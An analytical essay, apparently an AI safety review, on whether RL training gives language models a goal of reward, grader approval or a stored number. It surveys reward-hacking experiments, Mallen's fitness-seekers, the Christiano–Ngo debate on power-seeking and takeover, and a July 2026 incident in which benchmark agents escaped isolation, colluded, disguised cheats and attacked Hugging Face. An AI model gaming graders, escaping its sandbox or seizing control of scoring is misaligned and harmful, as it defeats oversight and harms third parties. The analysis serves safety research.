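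Once small models learn to hack, the habit carries over to other coding problems. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several Qwen models on tasks where they could cheat, then tested them on two other sets of programming problems, HumanEval and the harder LeetCode. The models cheated on both, though less on LeetCode, where cheating successfully is probably harder. In training, they began cheating at about the time they stopped improving at the real task or started getting worse at it. But all of these tasks use tests to check code, so a habit of gaming visible tests would explain the result as well as a general goal would.

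### Spread across tasks with one grader

The tests on o3 show more directly that a grader's influence can extend across tasks, but they involved only one imaginary grader, which scored code. Højmark and colleagues found that this influence almost certainly grew during training on short Python problems and the promise-breaking task. The evidence was mixed on coding problems that included an ethical dilemma and on practical programming exercises. They don't know why, but suggest that the models may have recalled the invented documents less often in those settings. In a second honesty task, which tempts the model to falsify reports, the late checkpoint's behaviour again depended much more than the early one's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

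Reasoning about graders has spread more widely than these tests can show, and OpenAI found that it also increased in games. One of the researchers who studied it offers an informal rule of thumb that it appears when it would have helped a model trained only on tasks that reward the outcome. When a user asks for a risky action and explicitly permits it, the task is clear and the model tends simply to do it. This sounds like a general strategy that the model uses selectively, but it would also fit a collection of habits, one of which is to think about the grader whenever the instructions are unclear.

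Other experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model can respond to many authorities without a goal that covers them all. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, then used invented documents to teach each version what one authority preferred. The versions changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The version trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

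A model that serves one authority can treat others' preferences as evidence about what that authority wants. In a training run with several graders, a model with the narrow goal of pleasing the developer could respond to tests, rubrics and reward models, assuming the developer chose them all. This is one reason Højmark and colleagues set authorities against each other in their main tests. When they did so, the version trained to please the grader and the version trained to please the leadership each generally followed its own authority on all four coding tests. The version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of them. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model's leaning towards graders.

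### One internal representation, or several?

If a model had one goal of scoring well, it might use the same internal representation of "being scored" on a coding task and a chat task. Finding a shared representation would not prove that the model had such a goal, but finding a separate one for each grader would make it more plausible that the model had learned a set of separate habits. No published study appears to have tested this directly across several kinds of grader, though existing work covers related questions.

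The closest research is on whether models represent being evaluated. It often uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried ten probes on a model built to study this awareness, using them to predict whether the model would produce a particular marker. AUC, the usual measure of such a probe, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Across four sets of test questions, the best probe had a median AUC of 0.661, and on two of the sets it might have been no better than guessing. Another probe reached 0.931 on one set but did worse than chance on another. This is weak evidence against a single, easily readable signal, but a model can recognize an evaluation without thinking about its score, and there may be a signal that a linear probe cannot read.

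*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a small two-layer network to probe more directly for reward information. According to the paper, earlier studies had predicted whether a model's next answer would be correct or extracted reward signals from its activity, but none had identified how models organize this information internally. Even a clear signal of expected correctness would still not settle whether mixed graders teach one goal or many, because a model that simply checks its work would have such a signal too.

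Beigi and colleagues examined internal activity in the reward model, not the policy. An Auditor trained to detect sycophantic exploits could also detect padded answers, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75–0.77. Transfer to or from code gaming was much weaker, at 0.55–0.62, and code gaming formed a separate cluster in the reward model's activity. Yet training the Hacker on code gaming had made it considerably more sycophantic. If both results are reliable, the link between code gaming and sycophancy in the policy is not explained by a close resemblance between the two exploits in the reward model.

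The most suggestive evidence comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues summarize. Linear probes showed that the model represented training environments differently depending on how easy they were to hack, and this difference grew during training. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader lowered its reward, so that representation was helping it score. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that was active across several biases, but all of them were biases of reward models. Neither result shows whether a model uses the same representation to anticipate a test suite as it does to anticipate a rubric judge or a person.

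## Whether the cheapest goal is the most dangerous one

Suppose training does give a model a single goal connected with its reward. The simplicity argument is most worrying if the easiest goal to learn is also the one most likely to make a capable model deceive people or take control of the system that scores it. The table compares the three candidates. How hard each goal is to learn follows from the earlier estimates, and the other columns are judgments about a model much more capable than those in the experiments described so far.

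| Goal | Likely cost | What a capable model would do | How far ahead it would plan | Would developers notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater's approval | Low, though the model must settle whose approval counts | Make work look good to that person, hide faults, control what they see | As long as the person's opinion matters, perhaps months | Often not, since the person it deceives may be the one checking |
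| A grader's verdict | Lowest, since "get a pass" is a familiar idea | Exploit the grader's mistakes, and mislead or replace the grader if it can | Until grading ends, which may be days on long tasks | Often, with a better grader kept out of training |
| The stored number | Higher, since the model never sees it | Seek good verdicts until it can reach the number, then overwrite it | Until the update uses the number, or indefinitely if it wants to protect it | Probably at first, since it has little reason to hide a successful attempt |

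The rows follow the causal chain, but the goals do not clearly become more dangerous from one row to the next, because the first may be the hardest to notice.

### Reward and its neighbours

The most developed account of how a goal's place in the chain affects its risk is Alex Mallen's, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. He calls an AI a fitness-seeker if it wants to influence how the model behaves in deployment, or wants something just before that in the chain. Reward is one such goal, and he argues that researchers have neglected its neighbours. He describes three idealized types:

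- A **reward-on-the-episode seeker** wants a high score for the current episode.
- A **return-on-the-action seeker** wants strong reinforcement for the single action it is taking.
- A **deployment influence seeker** wants to be the one doing the work after release, and will give up reward for that.

Each type of fitness-seeker has one goal that applies everywhere, and none needs to reason about the distant future. A schemer also has one goal, but it must keep working out that high scores serve its long-term plan. Mallen suggests that this extra reasoning might fade because it never changes what the model does in training, leaving a fitness-seeker.

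The earlier trend, in which goals later in the chain are more dangerous and harder to notice, is of little use for comparing the three referents in the table. Mallen's "reward" deliberately includes things just before the number, such as the score a reward model would assign, so he treats the verdict and the stored number as nearly the same target. In an appendix, he also mentions an AI that wants, above all, for things to look good to its developer, so that the developer never finds a reason to fix it. He considers this a highly natural motivation that could produce hard-to-notice misalignment without scheming. This motivation is a version of the approval goal, so the trend probably fails among the three referents.

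The difference between an episode's reward and an action's return takes a little algebra. The return on the action at step *t* is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. With one reward at the end and no discounting, every action in the invented coding episode has a return of 0.73, the same as the episode's reward. The two goals lead to identical behaviour, and training has no reason to prefer either.

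Developers could deliberately make the simplest goal different from the most dangerous one. In MONA, an overseer's approval of each action becomes part of that action's return. Developers could train a model this way, then set the approval term to zero when using it for real work. If the model had become a return-on-the-action seeker, it would be just as useful, but it would pursue only the return on its current action, and it would be hard to take over anything with a single action. Mallen finds this only partly reassuring. If the model gained control of the reward, it could easily increase the return on the earlier actions that had helped, so even a weak inclination to return favours might be enough for it to cooperate across actions.

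Clipping could unintentionally make a model that maximizes average return act differently from one that maximizes its influence on its own later behaviour. Suppose a safe option gives an advantage of 1 every time, while a gamble gives 20 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The return-maximizing model chooses the gamble, which averages 2. But suppose an advantage of 1 is already enough to raise an action's probability to the clipping limit, which is 28% in GLM-5's reasoning stage. Training then strengthens the safe option by 28% every time and the gamble by 28% one time in ten. The influence-maximizing model would choose the safe option, and training would favour it over the return-maximizing model.

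Mallen also thinks it quite plausible that the model would still care about return but stop distinguishing large returns from enormous ones. The effect is probably small in the pipelines described earlier, where most graders give scores between 0 and 1 and such a lopsided gamble would be rare. GRPO might also encourage sabotage because it compares sibling answers. If one answer spoiled its siblings' scores, its own advantage would rise, and training would strengthen that behavior. Mallen points out that a model with this habit might at least be less likely to collude with its copies.

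### Honest tests

Mallen expects that developers would notice a reward-on-the-episode seeker before it became very dangerous. One way to detect it is an "honest test", in which developers place the model in an isolated container, truthfully tell it that it has full control of its weights and training process there, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model will probably understand that doing this could prevent its release. If it cares only about reward in the current episode, it should take the reward anyway, whereas a deployment influence seeker should decline to avoid being detected.

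The test works only if the model believes the offer. It may reasonably suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train against whatever it did. The developers could build a record of honesty or train the model to trust such offers, but Mallen is not sure that either would work. If they repeatedly train against models that take the reward, they may also end up with models that doubt the offer or value their own deployment. Even a model that had pursued reward throughout training might feel that a choice leading to its removal was wrong, and treat the promise as irrelevant.

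An honest test also has to offer the model something it wants, and the usual offer best suits a model that is pursuing the stored number. A model that wants a grader's verdict might take over the grader, or might find nothing in the container whose verdict it cares about. A model that wants its developers' approval would expect them to dislike tampering, so it would decline the offer and look well aligned. A model that passes is therefore less likely to be pursuing the number, but it could easily be pursuing approval.

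Developers would have other evidence. They might catch a model trying to take control of its reward signal during ordinary training, or deliberately build reward-seeking models to study their behaviour. Mallen worries about how a developer would respond if it kept detecting misalignment. It could deploy the model anyway, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind its competitors, and training against the signs tends to favour models that hide them.

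### Does every version lead to seizing power?

Christiano thinks it matters little which version of reward a model pursues, even for how dangerous the model is. In his dispute with Ngo, he argued that all the plausible versions lead a capable model either to grab power or to behave badly enough that developers would train it further. A model that cares about people's evaluations can take control of what people see, and one that cares about something later in the chain could even kill the people and replace them.

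Ngo offered versions that he thought would not lead there. A model might care about avoiding low rewards on the particular computers used in its training, destroy those computers, and stop. The critic-pleasing model mentioned earlier could stop once it had rewritten its critic. A model that wants high reward only for itself, in this episode, might seek power without copying itself, and eventually lose coherence. Ngo thought none of these especially likely. He used them to argue that scoring well by taking over the scoring differs in kind from scoring well by doing tasks, and that getting from one to the other requires a specific hypothesis.

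Christiano replied that in every example the model still grabs power and does something bad, whether or not it cares about keeping the power. If developers train it not to do that, he expects them to end up with a model that grabs power and keeps it. Ngo questioned this too, arguing that a handful of attempted takeovers would influence the model very little compared with the rest of training, and might teach it only a narrow rule such as "don't take over datacenters".

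If the early attempts are small, the examples matter more than Christiano allows. People can replace a few wrecked computers, but they may not be able to regain control once they lose it. Christiano thought that models might first grab power in non-catastrophic ways, which would give developers a chance to correct course. His point about retraining is strongest against a developer that responds to each incident only with more of the same training, and Mallen's worry about honest tests is essentially the same. Christiano also accepted that a model following a collection of rules of thumb, with no goal close to reward, would not lead to a takeover in the same way.

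A simple calculation helps to show when a modest goal is enough. Suppose a model cares only about full marks on its task. It expects to get them with probability *h* by honest work, and with probability *s* by seizing control of the scoring, after allowing for the chance that somebody stops it. It seizes control when

$$s > h$$

Only a near-certain takeover would be worth attempting on an easy task, where *h* might be 0.95, but on an impossible task *h* is zero, and any chance of a successful takeover is enough because, unlike a person, this model has nothing else to lose. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen similarly argues that since humans are unpredictable, a sufficiently capable model may find that disempowering them is the most reliable way to get even something they would happily have given it.

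### Longer episodes, new graders and outside offers

How much control a model could gain depends on how much it can do in the period its goal covers. An episode is all the behaviour that shares a reward, so it need not match a single transcript, as Mallen notes. If developers reward a model separately for admitting its mistakes, the admission is a new episode. Several transcripts can also form one episode if they earn a joint reward. A model that expects its reward after building one training environment has little time to take over, whereas a model that regards its whole deployment as one episode has far more.

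Mallen therefore suggests assigning smaller jobs. A reward-seeker has less scope when told to "improve pre-training sample efficiency using this relatively small portion of the budget" than when told to "advance the frontier of AI capabilities". The drawback, as in any bureaucracy, is that agents with narrow jobs collaborate less well on the larger one.

Giving a model smaller jobs shortens its plans if it wants a verdict, which arrives when the job ends, or a stored reward number, which the training update soon uses. It shortens them less if the model wants approval, because a person's opinion can last for years. If a model already wanted approval, OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could reward it for planning further ahead.

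A model that generally aims for a good verdict adapts quickly when its grader changes, so developers may be able to redirect it with a little training, or just by describing the new reward. Mallen thinks they should always describe rewards honestly, because a model that learns during deployment would eventually discover any lies. But this flexibility also means the model does well only where somebody might check. In fields that are hard to check, including safety research, it may produce what Mallen calls "Potemkin work", which only looks sound. He considers this perhaps the biggest downside of fitness-seeking, and it can happen without the model seizing power.

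Outsiders can exploit the same responsiveness. A human or another AI could promise a model reward later in exchange for help now, and the promise would be credible as long as the outsider looked capable of winning, because giving the reward would take almost no resources. Mallen also thinks it plausible, though quite uncertain, that a model could act without any offer, guessing who will end up in power and helping them in the hope of a later reward.

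An outsider could probably win a model's cooperation more easily under some of the three goals than under others. Posing as a grader or a grateful user takes little more than a message. Raising the number used in a model's updates takes a copy of the model and the machinery to train it, so only a powerful outsider could offer that. Developers could make a pre-emptive offer by satisfying most of the model's goal for as long as it appears to cooperate. This is easy when the goal is a number, which they can set to the maximum. It is harder when the goal is approval, since approval given regardless of behaviour is hardly approval. Mallen calls the idea speculative and warns that it might make models less useful.

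He also worries about what happens when a goal stops making sense. If a model wants reward and sees strong evidence that nobody is computing it, the model may reflect on what to pursue instead and could end up with an ambitious long-term goal. This problem is most serious when the goal is the stored number, which usually does not exist after training.

### The Hugging Face incident

These arguments apply to a real incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

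*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Earlier accounts held that the agents were looking for the answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, for instance, described an AI that thought Hugging Face might have the answer key. The technology newsletter Platformer acknowledged that the investigation had corrected the newsletter's explanation of the attack.

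Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. So they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and just submitting the flag would have earned full marks.

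The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
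| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and to find solutions or past attempts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, which analysed the transcripts, was also one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.

The agents' behavior is fairly good evidence that something like the grader's verdict guided them. They expected an imaginary grader to reject a cheat that would have worked, so they gave it up. A simple habit of submitting the flag would not explain that. Their reasoning about altering transcripts concerned the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people. A model that wanted human approval would have had good reason to avoid breaking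 into a company, or at least to hide the break-in carefully.

The evidence about the stored number is weaker. An evaluation involves no update, so an agent could have been pursuing the number only if it acted as though it were in training. Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model that made an effort only when it believed it was in training would be useless in deployment, and its developer would discard it. That explains why agents still try to score well outside training, but the argument applies equally to the number, the verdict and an ordinary drive to succeed.

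Some behaviour does not fit an agent that wants only to pass its own task. Agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful for the others. One with a large remaining budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," because it had already seen the flag and believed that the scorer would disqualify it. Another agent dropped a risky experiment when it judged the danger to its own task too great. Patel suggested that earlier training might have given groups of agents a shared reward. If so, the episode in Mallen's sense would have covered many transcripts, and an agent could have scored well by helping a peer. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to collaborate in some training, but the investigators did not examine the training itself.

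The incident also changes what counts as a short-sighted goal. Cotra said that a typical reward hack a year earlier might have lasted minutes, and the most ambitious ones in an earlier METR report lasted hours. These agents worked on projects for days and seemed willing to start some that might take weeks. They also gathered general capabilities, such as better internet access, without a clear idea of how they would help. Passing a test is a modest goal, yet on impossible tasks it led to the kind of behaviour the inequality above would suggest. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

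Still, the investigators could not show where the motive came from. Cotra said that, according to OpenAI's report, some training runs had reinforced attempts to escape the agents' restricted environment, so habits must explain part of the behaviour, though not the whole plan. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but the transcripts came only from those that had found the others, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such behaviour is in general. Nobody changed the agents' beliefs about the scorer to see whether their actions would change too, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

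The case fits poorly with the expectation that developers will notice such goals early. OpenAI did notice, but its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the full extent became clear only after an attack on another company.

### Ranking cost and danger

The general goal of a good verdict is probably the shortest to specify, with the rater's approval a close second and the stored number last. At the invented rate, they need about 50, 52 and 150 bits. The stored number's last place is the most certain part of this ranking, because it also follows from the fact that the model never sees the number. The order of the first two is close to a guess and might reverse in a model trained mostly on conversations. These differences don't matter much unless training strongly favors short goals.

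Ranking the goals by danger gives a different order than ranking them by simplicity. The stored number is probably the most dangerous goal for a very capable model, because the model could satisfy it without doing good work or keeping people around, and could then want to protect the number indefinitely. The verdict probably comes next and approval last, since a model that wants approval needs people who can still give it. The danger ranking is much less certain than the simplicity ranking, because it rests on arguments about models that don't exist yet, and none of the experiments described so far compared the three goals in one model.

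The simplest goal is therefore probably not the most dangerous one if we judge each goal only by the harm it could do. But the chance that a model acquires a goal matters as much, and the evidence that models acquire a goal is strongest for the goal of getting a favorable verdict. That evidence includes an incident in which this goal seems to have helped motivate a serious crime. Seeking approval could also be more dangerous than its low ranking suggests. The ranking assumes that someone other than the person being flattered checks the work, but a model that wanted its developers' approval would be trying to please the people who decide whether to look more closely.
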